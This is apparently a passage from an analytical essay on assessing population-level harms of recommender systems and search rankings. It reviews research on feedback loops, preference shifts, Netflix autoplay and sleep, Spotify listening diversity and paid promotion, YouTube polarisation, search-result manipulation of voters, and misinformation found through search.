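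Several of these harms fall on people who may never open the app. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes users from providers, who made the items, and subjects, the people an item is about. Residents of a town in the news have a stake in which reports about it rank first, whether or not they read those reports.

Some entries, such as poor sleep, are bad in themselves, while exposure is only a step towards harm, since a child may see a frightening scene and be fine. But exposure is much easier to count. Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, matched nearly 23 million film ratings with warnings from Does the Dog Die?, a website where people vote on whether a film contains things that others may want to avoid. They measured amplification for each user by dividing the share of her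 recommendations that carry a given warning by the share of her past viewing that carried it, then subtracting one. If 10% of the films she has watched contain gore and 15% of her recommendations do, the amplification is 50%. The baseline is her own viewing history, which makes the figure less reliable if an earlier recommender helped to produce that history.

Unequal chances for creators are the hardest case to fit under the definition of population-level harm. If total listening stays the same, the plays one musician loses go to others, so the average number of plays per musician can't fall. The harm could appear only in a rate, such as the share of musicians who reach enough listeners to earn a living.

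### Feedback loops and changing preferences

A recommender trains on behaviour it has shaped, so the feedback loop that keeps popular titles popular can also distort its estimate of one person's taste. Suppose a viewer likes thrillers and comedies equally but, by chance, 60% of her first plays are thrillers. If the service fills her page in proportion to her past plays, and she plays what she sees, the share stays at 60% and the data appear to confirm a preference she doesn't have. If the service favours the leading genre more strongly, by squaring each genre's share and rescaling, thrillers go from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, even though her taste hasn't changed.

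*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated such loops using records of Amazon purchases and of listening on the music service Last.fm. The simulated users followed a recommendation with a fixed probability and otherwise chose for themselves, and the recommender retrained at intervals. At the end of the simulation, users who relied more on recommendations could appear to have more varied habits. But when the researchers held reliance constant and followed users over time, variety fell with every recommender. Popularity often became more concentrated as well. But the music data covered only 366 listeners between 2006 and 2008, and *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a real experiment at Netflix in which better recommendations moved viewing towards moderately popular titles. The simulation is still a good reason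 to distrust measurements taken at only one point in time.

The loop can also defeat an attempt to reduce harm. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that showed randomly chosen users clips of celebrities telling them to go to bed, and boosted these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated users' interest in celebrity videos and served more of them after the clips revealed it. They describe this as the system correcting a mistake about what people wanted, but it worked against the goal of protecting sleep.

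A recommender might change people's preferences as well as learn about them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that software trained to maximise long-term engagement has an incentive to do so, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. If people who like one predictable kind of video click more, training will favour sequences of recommendations that give other users the same taste, even if no engineer intends it.

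They proposed predicting the shift before launching a recommender. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how users' preferences would develop under the new system, and designers compare that with paths they consider safe. These include keeping the original preferences and following the "natural" path, which they approximated by giving users random recommendations. In their simulation, the recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, and one that optimised only one step ahead scored 5.71. When they valued the chosen items by users' original preferences, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the other scored 1.99. Penalising departures from the safe paths raised the long-term recommender's score on original preferences to 6.21, but lowered its engagement score by about 30%, to 5.28.

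The users in this experiment were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting that rewarded manipulation. They acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice. Their baseline is also debatable, since random suggestions are hardly a natural way to discover films or music.

Later work has made it look harder to decide which preferences should count. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Bob, who hates conspiracy videos but would come to love them after watching one. He would rate the first at −100 and each later one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of these ratings will show him the videos if it plans more than two steps ahead. A system that goes by his initial preferences won't, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing him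 conspiracy videos forever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. The paper compares eight such rules, and every one either permits influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that it often recommends doing nothing. The mathematics alone can't determine which influence is acceptable, because the same numbers could describe a man who hates opera but would come to love it after being made to watch one.

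*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting the amount and speed of change instead. It compares a person's preferences with how they would have developed under a baseline, and caps both the total divergence and the size of any single step. This avoids deciding which preferences are right, but somebody still has to choose the baseline and the caps, and a strict cap would also slow welcome changes. These later proposals, like the 2022 one, are theoretical and explain how a recommender could shift preferences, but they don't show that one has.

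### Free choice and good taste

On one view, an adult who starts a fourth episode at one in the morning has knowingly chosen it over sleep, and anyone who calls the result a harm is overruling her. Rose's arithmetic strengthens this objection somewhat, because undoing the shift in the example would spare about one person in 900 from becoming a case but change the home page for all 900. Rose called this the prevention paradox: a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person in it. As *Combating Disease Mongering* points out, he also warned that everyone is exposed to the side effects. In one trial he cited, a cholesterol drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in a thousand each year.

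People choose from what they see, so a service that decides which tastes a viewer gets to discover is partly responsible for her choices. Bookshops and television schedulers also decide what people come across, so this influence alone isn't enough to show harm. The argument is stronger when the viewer can't tell that a ranking is steering her. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) shows in a mathematical model that users can limit unwanted shifts in their opinions by consuming less of what the system recommends. To do this, they first have to know about the influence.

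Another reply is that free choices can leave everyone in a position nobody wants. Haidt and Rausch describe a study in which American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram, but were willing to pay to have most of their fellow students give up the apps along with them. This argument is strong for social media but weak for Netflix, which a person can leave without losing touch with her friends.

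The objection also applies only to adults who bear the consequences themselves. Children, struggling musicians and people who share the road with a sleepy driver haven't chosen anything. A choice can be both free and harmful, as smoking is. Someone can accept that late-night viewing damages health and still deny that the state should do anything about it.

A service could avoid interfering with most people by helping only those at high risk, for example with a reminder for very heavy viewers. John argues in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* that there are good ethical reasons both to protect the people in most danger and to improve the overall outcome, and that these aims can conflict. Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf (2026) warn in *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* that money and attention tend to shift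 towards measures aimed at individuals, because their results are easier to see, while the conditions that cause the problem remain. They add that measures for everyone can widen inequalities if better-off people benefit more. Another drawback of targeting on a streaming service is that the company must work out who is vulnerable.

The other main objection is that regulators would define good taste. Kovacs and colleagues avoid some of this by relying on warnings that audiences write for one another. They insist that sensitive material should stay available, with each user free to avoid it. Ekstrand and colleagues want users, creators and others affected to help set a recommender's goals through a democratic process. They point out that designers already make these judgements, usually without asking anyone. That fairly answers the claim that leaving companies alone keeps values out of ranking,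 but a democratic process can still let a majority impose its taste, as a regulator could.

Some effects are more widely accepted as harms than others. Almost everyone agrees that it is bad for people to sleep too little or to believe that a useless treatment cures cancer. Whether a narrower range of news is harmful is more contentious, because somebody has to decide which topics citizens ought to know about. Researchers can establish that listening has become concentrated on fewer artists, but not that this is worse, since some people value a shared culture more than a varied one. An assessment could report this concentration without treating it as a harm.

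## Evidence from video and music streaming

The third claim in the case for assessment is that there is evidence of population-level harm. Experiments on streaming services show fairly precisely how recommenders and autoplay change what people watch and hear, but they show much less about later effects on those people, such as sleeping or feeling worse, or about effects on the musicians whose songs the services rank.

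### How much viewing the ranking causes

Netflix attributes about 80% of viewing hours to recommendations, but that figure only records where on the screen people found what they watched.

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, researchers at Netflix and two universities estimated what members would have done under other rankings. They fitted a model of daily choices to the records of two million American members, who had about 7,000 titles to choose from. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16%, compared with 12% for a popularity ranking. Going back to the kind of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier would reduce it by 4%. Most viewing that starts from a recommendation would therefore still happen in some form, because members would search for a title or pick something else from worse recommendations.

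Engagement means watching something on a given day, so the estimates don't measure how long members watch. The estimates also rely on the assumption that differences in what Netflix shows to otherwise similar members are as good as random. The researchers checked the model against an experiment in which some members were shown more titles of certain kinds and others fewer. The model's predictions of how members would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did.

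The model also helps to explain why a member who gets a recommendation for a title is much more likely to watch it than an average member who doesn't. In the model, 51.3% of that gap exists because Netflix recommends titles to people who already lean towards them. Another 6.8% is the effect that a recommendation would have on anyone. The remaining 41.9% comes from targeting, because Netflix tends to recommend a title to the people whose choices a recommendation changes most. A distressing drama does more harm if the viewers it gains this way are vulnerable, but the researchers averaged over all titles and did not look at who the persuadable viewers were.

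A 2025 experiment directly measured the effect of a smaller change. For 60 days between February and April, Netflix gave some of 8.56 million subscribers an old version of its recommender and the rest the normal version, which engineers kept updating. Both groups had the same catalogue, so the comparison isolates the recommender's effect. According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, the updates raised viewing hours by 0.37%, plays by 0.62% and the number of different titles people played by 1.2%.

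For someone who watches an hour a day, 0.37% is about 13 seconds. Across the 97 billion hours members watched in the first half of 2026, it would be roughly 360 million hours. Neither number measures whether the time was well spent. Members watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, if that came sooner) and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up, but the share of plays that received a thumbs-up fell slightly. The researchers, who all worked for Netflix, suggest that some of the extra plays were marginal titles that people would otherwise have skipped. That could mean slight overconsumption, or just that people enjoyed a little more television. The researchers did not measure sleep or wellbeing, which might have helped distinguish the two.

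*WatchLens* (2026) describes an experiment on a site that researchers built to study short-video recommendations. They kept the videos, the main feed and the interface the same, and changed only the recommendations next to the video a person was watching. Each participant tried the different versions, in varying order. People watched for longer in one sitting when the site recommended videos similar to the current one. This is good evidence that ranking alone can lengthen a session, although it is much easier to keep watching short clips than films.

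### Autoplay and sleep

Outside researchers can test Netflix's autoplay without the company's help because members can switch it off. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) recruited 76 American adults who watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never turned autoplay off. The researchers randomly assigned half to switch it off for 10 to 17 days in the summer of 2023. Participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix and gave them to the researchers.

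Compared with the control group, people without autoplay watched 21 minutes less a day, and their sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter. They paused about 24 seconds longer between episodes. The time between sessions did not change detectably, which suggests that they stopped sooner but came back just as often. The experiment isolates the effect of autoplay but not that of the ranking, because the home page and the order of episodes stayed the same.

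A reduction of 21 minutes is remarkably large for people who normally watched about 50 minutes a day, and there are several reasons to think the lasting effect is smaller:

- Both groups watched more than they had in the previous six months, perhaps because the study made them think about Netflix. The group without autoplay increased its viewing by less, so the 21 minutes is a difference between two increases.
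- The records show what Netflix played, whether or not anyone was watching. Several participants said they used Netflix to relax or fall asleep. With autoplay on, episodes may keep running after a viewer has nodded off, and some of the 21 minutes may be video that nobody saw.
- To judge how unusual the change was, the researchers compared it with 164 earlier periods of the same length. But those periods overlap heavily. Six months contain only about 16 separate periods of 11 days, so the estimate of normal variation is rougher than it looks.

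Even if the true effect is half as large, autoplay changes viewing time more than two months of improvements to Netflix's ranking did. It is also on by default, so many people haven't really chosen it. *Don't Let Netflix Drive the Bus* (Schaffner, Stefanescu and colleagues, 2023) found signs that many members don't know they can turn it off. In the experiment, 62% of participants said beforehand that they were reluctant to let programmes play automatically, although all of them had autoplay on. Yet 95% felt in control of how long they watched. After trying Netflix without autoplay, about a third of the treatment group planned to leave it off, while about half wanted it back, often because they didn't want to reach for the remote.

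People who watch less don't necessarily sleep more. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* cites earlier research that links binge-watching to poorer physical health and wellbeing, but that research doesn't show which causes which. The experiment could have addressed this by recording when participants went to bed, but it measured only viewing. The study of bedtime reminders by Luo and colleagues didn't measure sleep either, only use of an app.

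The autoplay experiment helps show how large a sleep experiment would have to be. If people spent a quarter of the 21 minutes sleeping instead, switching autoplay off would add about five minutes of sleep a night. Detecting that difference would take about 2,000 people in each group, assuming sleep has a standard deviation of one hour, as in the earlier example. That is far more than 38, but outside researchers could manage it.

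### Less variety for each listener, more across listeners

The best-known experiment on audio recommendations concerns variety. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) studied 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, they all saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home page. For the treatment group, an algorithm chose podcasts it predicted each person would like, based mostly on the music they played. The control group saw the most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country. Nothing else differed, so the experiment isolates the effect of personalised recommendations compared with popularity-based ones.

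Personalisation raised the number of podcasts streamed per person by 28.9%. The starting point was only 0.077 podcasts per person, so the increase amounts to about one extra podcast for every 45 people. Among those who streamed anything, individual listening was 11.5% less varied in the treatment group, but listening differed 6.0% more from person to person.

An example with four listeners shows how both can happen. The entropy of a person's listening, −Σ *s* ln *s*, measures her individual variety, where *s* is the share of her streams in each category. It is zero if she listens to only one category. The measure of variety across people compares each person's mix with the group's average mix, and is zero if everyone has the same mix.

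| Listener | Everyone sees the same popular podcasts | Each sees personalised podcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Half comedy, half true crime | All comedy |
| Ben | Half comedy, half true crime | All true crime |
| Chloe | Half comedy, half true crime | All sport |
| Dev | Half comedy, half true crime | All business |
| Variety for each listener | 0.69 | 0 |
| Variety across listeners | 0 | 0.25 |

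With personalised recommendations, each listener hears fewer kinds of podcast, while the group as a whole hears more. A recommender can also make each person's listening more varied and the group's less varied. Holtz and colleagues give the example of four people who each play a different item until a recommender steers them all to the same two. They note that a 2019 experiment by Lee and Hosanagar found roughly this pattern in another setting and with another algorithm.

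Holtz and colleagues call the 11.5% fall in individual variety non-causal because better recommendations drew in people who would otherwise have streamed nothing, and someone who tries a single podcast has little variety. They then estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast under either list, and still found a fall. But variety rose when the average included everyone, with people who streamed nothing counted as zero. So personalisation narrowed the listening of people who would have tried a podcast anyway, and persuaded some others to try one.

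Streams from parts of the app that the experiment did not change also rose, by 10.5%, and were 3.3% less varied. This might mean that recommendations had begun to change people's tastes, or that people who had found a show on the home page went back to it through search or their library.

Holtz and colleagues also summarise a study of Spotify's records by Anderson and colleagues (2020). The music people chose themselves was more varied than the music the algorithm chose. People whose listening became more varied over time did so by moving away from algorithmic recommendations. Those with varied habits were also less likely to leave Spotify and more likely to start paying. The study was not an experiment, so these are correlations. Someone who wants two hours of quiet piano music while she works, for example, may well choose an algorithmic playlist because its tracks are all alike. Even so,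 the link with retention gives Spotify a commercial reason to avoid narrowing people's listening.

More recent experiments are more favourable to recommenders. In Spotify's 2026 test, GLIDE, the language model that suggests podcasts, increased streams of shows that were new to the listener, which suggests that recommenders do not inevitably narrow what people listen to. At Netflix, the 2025 updates moved recommendations and viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles. The usual measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of all titles' shares, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. A fall of 1.2% is about the same as going from 1,000 equally popular titles to 1,012.

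The gains went mostly to moderately popular titles, and the less popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing. The researchers attribute this to Netflix's algorithm falling back on popular titles when it has too little information about a member's other tastes. Improvements let it detect interest in moderately popular titles, but the least popular ones still have too few viewers for it to learn from. A better recommender can thus reduce concentration without helping the most obscure titles.

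### Musicians' chances and paid promotion

Music recommenders may treat men and women differently. *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues, 2021) tested several recommenders on listening records from Last.fm, and most exaggerated women listeners' preference for popular music. The tests used only past data, so they don't show what people would have played if given these recommendations. They also don't cover the treatment of artists, for whom exposure matters directly because they earn royalties from streams.

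*Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (2020) raises the concern that a recommender may exaggerate listeners' existing preference for men. Retraining could then make the imbalance worse. As a hypothetical example, suppose women perform 25% of the songs people choose for themselves, and the recommender gives women only four-fifths of their share of recent plays. If half of all plays come from recommendations, women's share falls to 22.5% after one round and 21.5% after two, then settles at about 20.8% because people still choose half of the songs themselves. If every play came from recommendations, it would keep falling toward zero. The effect therefore depends on how much people rely on recommendations, which Spotify can measure but outsiders mostly can't.

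Another concern is paid promotion through Discovery Mode, which Spotify launched in 2020. If Spotify takes a share *c* of the royalties on the affected streams as commission, those streams have to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*) for the artist to break even. A 30% commission, for example, would require 43% more streams.

Not every song can gain that much, because people have limited time to listen. If all the artists competing for the same listeners join, their ranking may barely change while they all earn less. Some may then feel they have to take part to keep their place. However, an unknown band with no money for advertising can pay for promotion out of later royalties. Spotify says many independent musicians have praised the scheme.

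In November 2025, Spotify subscriber Genevieve Capolongo sued the company in a federal court in New York. Her complaint, *Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify* (2025), calls Spotify's Discovery Mode a modern version of payola, the practice of secretly paying radio stations to play songs. She alleged that hidden payments had influenced the recommendations Spotify sold her as "personalized". She said she kept hearing Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber although she preferred music outside the mainstream.

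Spotify called the allegations nonsense, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify calls ‘payola’ lawsuit ‘nonsense’ as class action targets playlist practices*. The company said that Discovery Mode affects only Radio, Autoplay and certain Mixes, not Discover Weekly or the AI DJ, two of the features named in the complaint.

Capolongo's experience is weak evidence of paid influence, because a recommender that favours popular songs would produce the same result without any payment. Spotify could test for paid influence by ignoring the payments when it recommends songs to a random group of listeners, then comparing what they hear with what everyone else hears. The comparison would show how much exposure a paying artist gains and which other artists lose exposure.

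The court never considered such evidence. In April 2026 Judge John Koeltl sent the dispute to private arbitration and dismissed the class claims, because Capolongo had accepted Spotify's terms of use. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit* reports that she had objected to the arbitration agreement partly on the grounds that it gave her too little access to Spotify's evidence. The judge did not rule on whether Discovery Mode is lawful, according to The IP Press' *Capolongo v. Spotify and Platform-Controlled Dispute Design*.

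### YouTube and political opinions

YouTube is a borderline case because people watch it as they watch television and its recommender works much like Netflix's, but anyone can upload a video. Most of the research on YouTube concerns politics, particularly whether the recommender leads people towards extreme views.

The findings conflict. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one study that found a filter bubble (a run of recommendations that match a person's existing views), especially for right-leaning users, and another, by Ledwich and Zaitsev, that found the recommender favoured mainstream and politically neutral channels. Part of the disagreement comes from the studies' different baselines. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes one researcher's conclusion that people who followed the algorithm at random would probably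 see less radical content than they typically do now. The baseline there is people's own choices, which are already extreme for some users.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 Americans on whether recommendations change opinions. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube. In the first three experiments, on gun control and the minimum wage, participants began with one video and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four recommendations drawn from YouTube's own. Some participants got three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that disagreed, while others got two of each. The videos came from the same pool, so the comparison isolates the effect of the mix of recommendations.

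The slanted mix changed what people watched. Among liberals, the share of liberal videos chosen was 6 percentage points higher under the slanted mix than under the balanced mix. Among conservatives, it was 12 points lower. The slanted mix also changed how long some moderates watched. In one study, those who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer, and in another, those who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less. These differences are big for a session that averaged 23 minutes, and the second shows that a ranking that matches the previous video can also make people leave sooner.

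Opinions barely changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the largest significant effect was 0.05, among moderates who started with a conservative video about the minimum wage. Most of the other effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea, that people become more radical as recommendations grow more extreme. Participants watched a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and which series they watched made no detectable difference to their opinions. The political side of the videos did shift moderates' opinions a little. Liu and colleagues also found that YouTube's actual recommendations did not become more extreme from one video to the next, and were slightly more moderate after an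 extreme video.

Each experiment involved a single viewing session, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects of months of use or effects on a small, susceptible group. The recommendations in the experiments also took no account of each person's history.

Some of this probably carries over to services with a licensed catalogue. People chose largely from what the site showed them, and there is no obvious reason why Netflix members would behave differently. The results on opinion are harder to apply. Netflix mostly offers drama, comedy and documentaries, and a long series might affect a person's attitudes differently from a short argument about the minimum wage. Netflix also relies heavily on personalisation, which the experiments left out. The finding that political opinions barely changed is not evidence about sleep or distress, which are more plausible harms for a film service.

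### Harms that remain unmeasured

The evidence for streaming is therefore uneven. In the table, "experiment" means that researchers randomly changed a ranking or a feature.

| Possible harm | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lost time | Experiments: autoplay lengthens viewing considerably, and better ranking lengthens it slightly | Whether people regret the extra time |
| Lost sleep | Correlations with binge-watching | An experiment that records sleep |
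| Narrower listening | An experiment on people new to podcasts on Spotify | Effects over months, and any harm that follows |
| Concentration on hits | An experiment at Netflix, in which updates slightly reduced it | A similar test for music |
| More extreme politics | Experiments on a site like YouTube, with little effect | Long use and personalised rankings |
| Unequal chances for musicians | Tests on past data, and disputed allegations | Songs' exposure with and without payment |
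| Worse mental health, or distress in children | Not measured in any of the experiments above | Viewing records matched with health data |

For the last two rows, the main obstacle is that the companies hold the data. Netflix has records of what it recommended to each member and what the member played, but it doesn't know who later became depressed. Health researchers may know that, but not what was on the home page. People can partly solve this by requesting their viewing records and giving them to researchers, as in the autoplay experiment. The team used those records to see what each participant watched and when, but did not collect the other titles on the page, which they would have needed to study the ranking.

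Companies also decide what to publish. Holtz and colleagues reported percentage changes in variety with Spotify's permission, but left some counts out of their tables for confidentiality.

Netflix already runs much of the experiment that an assessment would need. It regularly withholds recommender updates from a small share of members to measure how much the updates improve viewing. It could also ask some members of both groups how they sleep and whether they regret the time they spend watching. But this test compares the recommender only with a recent version of itself. To measure the effect of personalisation as a whole, Netflix would have to give some members an unpersonalised page for months. A model built by its own researchers predicts that engagement would fall, so the company has a strong commercial reason not to run that test voluntarily.

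## Evidence from search engines and news services

Outside researchers need less help from the companies to study search than to study streaming, because they can copy a page of results, change its order and see how people respond. Most of their work concerns how search results affect people's beliefs and voting intentions. The DSA already requires the largest search engines to consider these risks.

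### Result order and undecided voters

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson ran the best-known experiments, described in *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) and Its Possible Impact* (2015). They built a mock search engine that listed 30 real web pages about an election, six to a results page. One group saw the web pages favouring candidate A at the top and those favouring candidate B at the bottom, and another group saw the reverse. In the American experiments, a third group saw an order that favoured neither. Participants said how they would vote before and after searching for up to 15 minutes. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, so the design isolates the effect of the ranking.

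| Experiment | Participants | Election | Rise in votes for the favoured candidate | Showed no awareness of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, first | 102 | Australia, 2010 | 48.4% | 75% |
| San Diego, second | 102 | Australia, 2010 | 63.3% | 85% |
| San Diego, third | 102 | Australia, 2010 | 36.7% | 100% |
| United States, online | 2,100 | Australia, 2010 | 37.1% | 91.4% |
| India, during the campaign | 2,150 | India, 2014 | 10.6% | 99.5% |

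The rises are easy to misread because they are percentages of a candidate's initial supporters, not of all participants. In India, 728 of the 2,150 participants at first chose the candidate their search results would favour, and 805 chose that candidate afterwards. The increase of 77 is 10.6% of 728. Zweig's *Watching the watchers* recalculated the shift as 2% to 4% of all the voters in each group, depending on the candidate.

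That figure compares people's votes before and after searching. The effect is larger when the comparison is with groups whose results favoured a rival, because candidates mostly lost votes in those groups. Measured this way, favourable results raised each candidate's vote by about 5 to 7 percentage points. In the American online experiment, which had a neutral group, 70% of participants chose Julia Gillard when the results favoured her, 54% when they favoured neither candidate, and 33% when they favoured Tony Abbott.

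These are large effects for a few minutes of searching, but the Americans knew almost nothing about either Australian candidate. Those who said they knew the candidates fairly well shifted half as much as the others. The Indian voters knew their candidates and were in the middle of a campaign, which probably explains much of why they shifted less.

The higher figures that Epstein often cites should be treated with more caution. In *America's Digital Shield* (2023), his testimony to the US Senate, he called a shift of 20% or more typical, with 60% to 80% in some demographic groups. The Indian result comes close to 20% only when the analysis excludes 56 people who moved away from the favoured candidate. Epstein and Robertson argued that a search engine could learn not to show such people biased results, but they identified these people from their responses in the experiment. The 80% figure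 comes from moderate Republicans in the online experiment, one of many subgroups that Epstein and Robertson examined. Zweig points out that anyone who checks enough small groups will find a large shift in one of them by chance.

Epstein and Robertson also estimated the largest winning margin that a biased search engine could overturn in a two-way race. They multiplied the share of voters who are online, the share of those who are undecided, and the percentage rise in votes for the favoured candidate. If 80% are online, 10% of them are undecided and the rise is 25%, the margin is 2 percentage points. They described this rise as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed, which Zweig correctly disputes. If undecided voters start out evenly divided, a 25% rise means that one in eight switches. The formula still works because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the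 other, so the margin among these voters changes by 25 points. With the Indian figure of 10.6% for the rise, the formula gives about 0.8 points, which would matter only in a very close election.

The estimate assumes that every undecided voter online sees the biased results and that no other influence counteracts them. Participants in the experiments had no other sources while they searched, whereas real voters also have newspapers, friends and campaign advertising. Epstein and Robertson acknowledged that familiarity and outside influences might reduce or cancel the effect, and that it might last only hours. They replied that real voters would see biased results repeatedly over weeks.

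Later work by Epstein's group supports parts of this. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reports a rise of 39.0%, close to the earlier online result, in research with 3,600 people in 39 countries. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that shifts grow when people see similarly biased content repeatedly. That answers the objection that one exposure is too few, but an experiment that repeats the same bias still leaves out the rival sources.

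All of this research shows what a search engine could do if its results consistently favoured one side. Finding out whether any real search engine does this requires a record of the results people actually get.

### What Google showed and what people chose

Robertson later led a study that collected such records, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked Americans to install a browser extension that saved their Google results during the 2018 and 2020 election campaigns. *Nature* published the study in 2023. According to Northeastern University, the published analysis covers 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020.

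The researchers scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. They then compared strong Republicans with strong Democrats on the news in their search results, the results they clicked, and all the news they visited online.

| Average gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
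| Results they clicked | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

For comparison, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* differ by 0.026. Google therefore showed the two groups fairly similar news, and they chose more partisan news than it showed them. Differences in age and search terms explain part of the small gap in what they saw.

Unreliable news sites were also rare, appearing on 0.72% of the average participant's results pages in 2020. About 7% of participants made 90% of the clicks on these sites.

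This is good evidence against the idea that Google gives each party its own version of the news. It is weaker evidence about harm in general, because it compares users with one another. If Google's ranking misled Democrats and Republicans equally, the gap between them would be zero. Rose described the same problem in a population where everyone smokes. The study also had no baseline ranking, so it can't show whether another order would have led people to more reliable sites. Averages over several hundred people could also hide serious effects on the few who click most of the unreliable news.

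### Searching to check a false story

Media literacy guides often tell people to search online when they doubt a story. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested this advice in five experiments. Americans judged popular articles, some true and some false or misleading, and six professional fact-checkers assessed the same articles.

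In the first experiment, the researchers randomly encouraged some people to search before answering. Across 2,275 judgements of false articles, those people were 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false article true, an increase of 19%. In the next three experiments, people judged an article first and then again after searching:

- For articles less than 48 hours old, belief in false ones rose by 7.1 points.
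- For the same articles three to six months later, it rose by 6.6 points, so the problem was not only that fact-checks had yet to appear.
- For articles about COVID-19 in June 2020, it rose by 6.7 points.

Among people who had correctly judged a new article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false.

A fifth experiment recorded the top ten Google results that people saw. Searching increased belief in false stories mainly among people who got low-quality results. The researchers attribute this to "data voids", topics on which a search engine can find little except unreliable pages. A false story often uses distinctive phrases that mainstream outlets don't, so searching for them may return mostly copies of the story.

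These experiments compare searching with not searching, so they estimate the combined effect of the query, the available pages and the ranking. People who got poor results may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their beliefs. To isolate the effect of the ranking, researchers would have to show the same pages in different orders to people who typed the same query.

Ranking results better might not help much in a data void. If all ten pages that match a phrase repeat a false story, any ranking of them is misleading. The search engine would have to interpret the query more broadly, warn the user or show fewer results. The harm is still real, but much of it comes from what people have published and what the user typed.

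Searching online doesn't always make misinformation seem more credible. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* describes a study of 104 people who watched misleading videos and then looked for information online. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. However, they had found the videos rather unconvincing to begin with, and the study had far fewer participants than Aslett and colleagues' experiments. Reliable pages were also probably easier to find about COVID-19 than they are about an obscure news story.

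### Harms that relevance scores miss

Engineers usually judge a search engine by whether it puts relevant results near the top. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) asked what is missed by judging search engines this way. They ran three workshops at the University of Glasgow in which 21 people examined how two rankers ordered Wikipedia articles. One matched the words of the query, and the other used a neural network to reorder the first 100 of those matches by meaning.

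For the query "famous doctor", the word-matching ranker scored 0.09 on a standard relevance scale from 0 to 1, and the neural ranker scored 1. But participants noticed that the neural ranker's doctors were mostly men and mostly European. A person who saw that pattern across many searches might form a false idea of who practises medicine. A relevance score doesn't measure this, because it gives each doctor the same credit and covers only one query at a time.

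The neural ranker may not have caused the pattern. Wikipedia may have more articles about European men who were doctors than about other doctors, and the neural ranker could reorder only the articles that the first ranker found. The word-matching ranker is also a poor baseline, since it found so few doctors. A fairer test would compare the top ten with all the doctors in the catalogue.

In the last exercise, the researchers secretly added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of one article, a biography of Helen Keaney. The article rose from 17th place into the top five for the query "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. Participants had come to look for faults, yet most accepted the results until the researchers repeatedly asked them to look more closely. The neural ranker's earlier success seems to have made them trust it.

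Participants also worried about misinformation, the absence of minority views, political polarisation, and having no way to challenge a ranking. The workshops did not measure whether search causes these harms. The sample was small, and the researchers chose the queries. Still, the exercises show that users can suggest harms for an assessment to measure, and that they can't reliably detect manipulation on their own.

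### Answers written by AI

Many search engines now put a written answer above the results. Google calls its version AI Overviews. The search engine retrieves pages that match the query, and a language model summarises them, with links to some of the pages.

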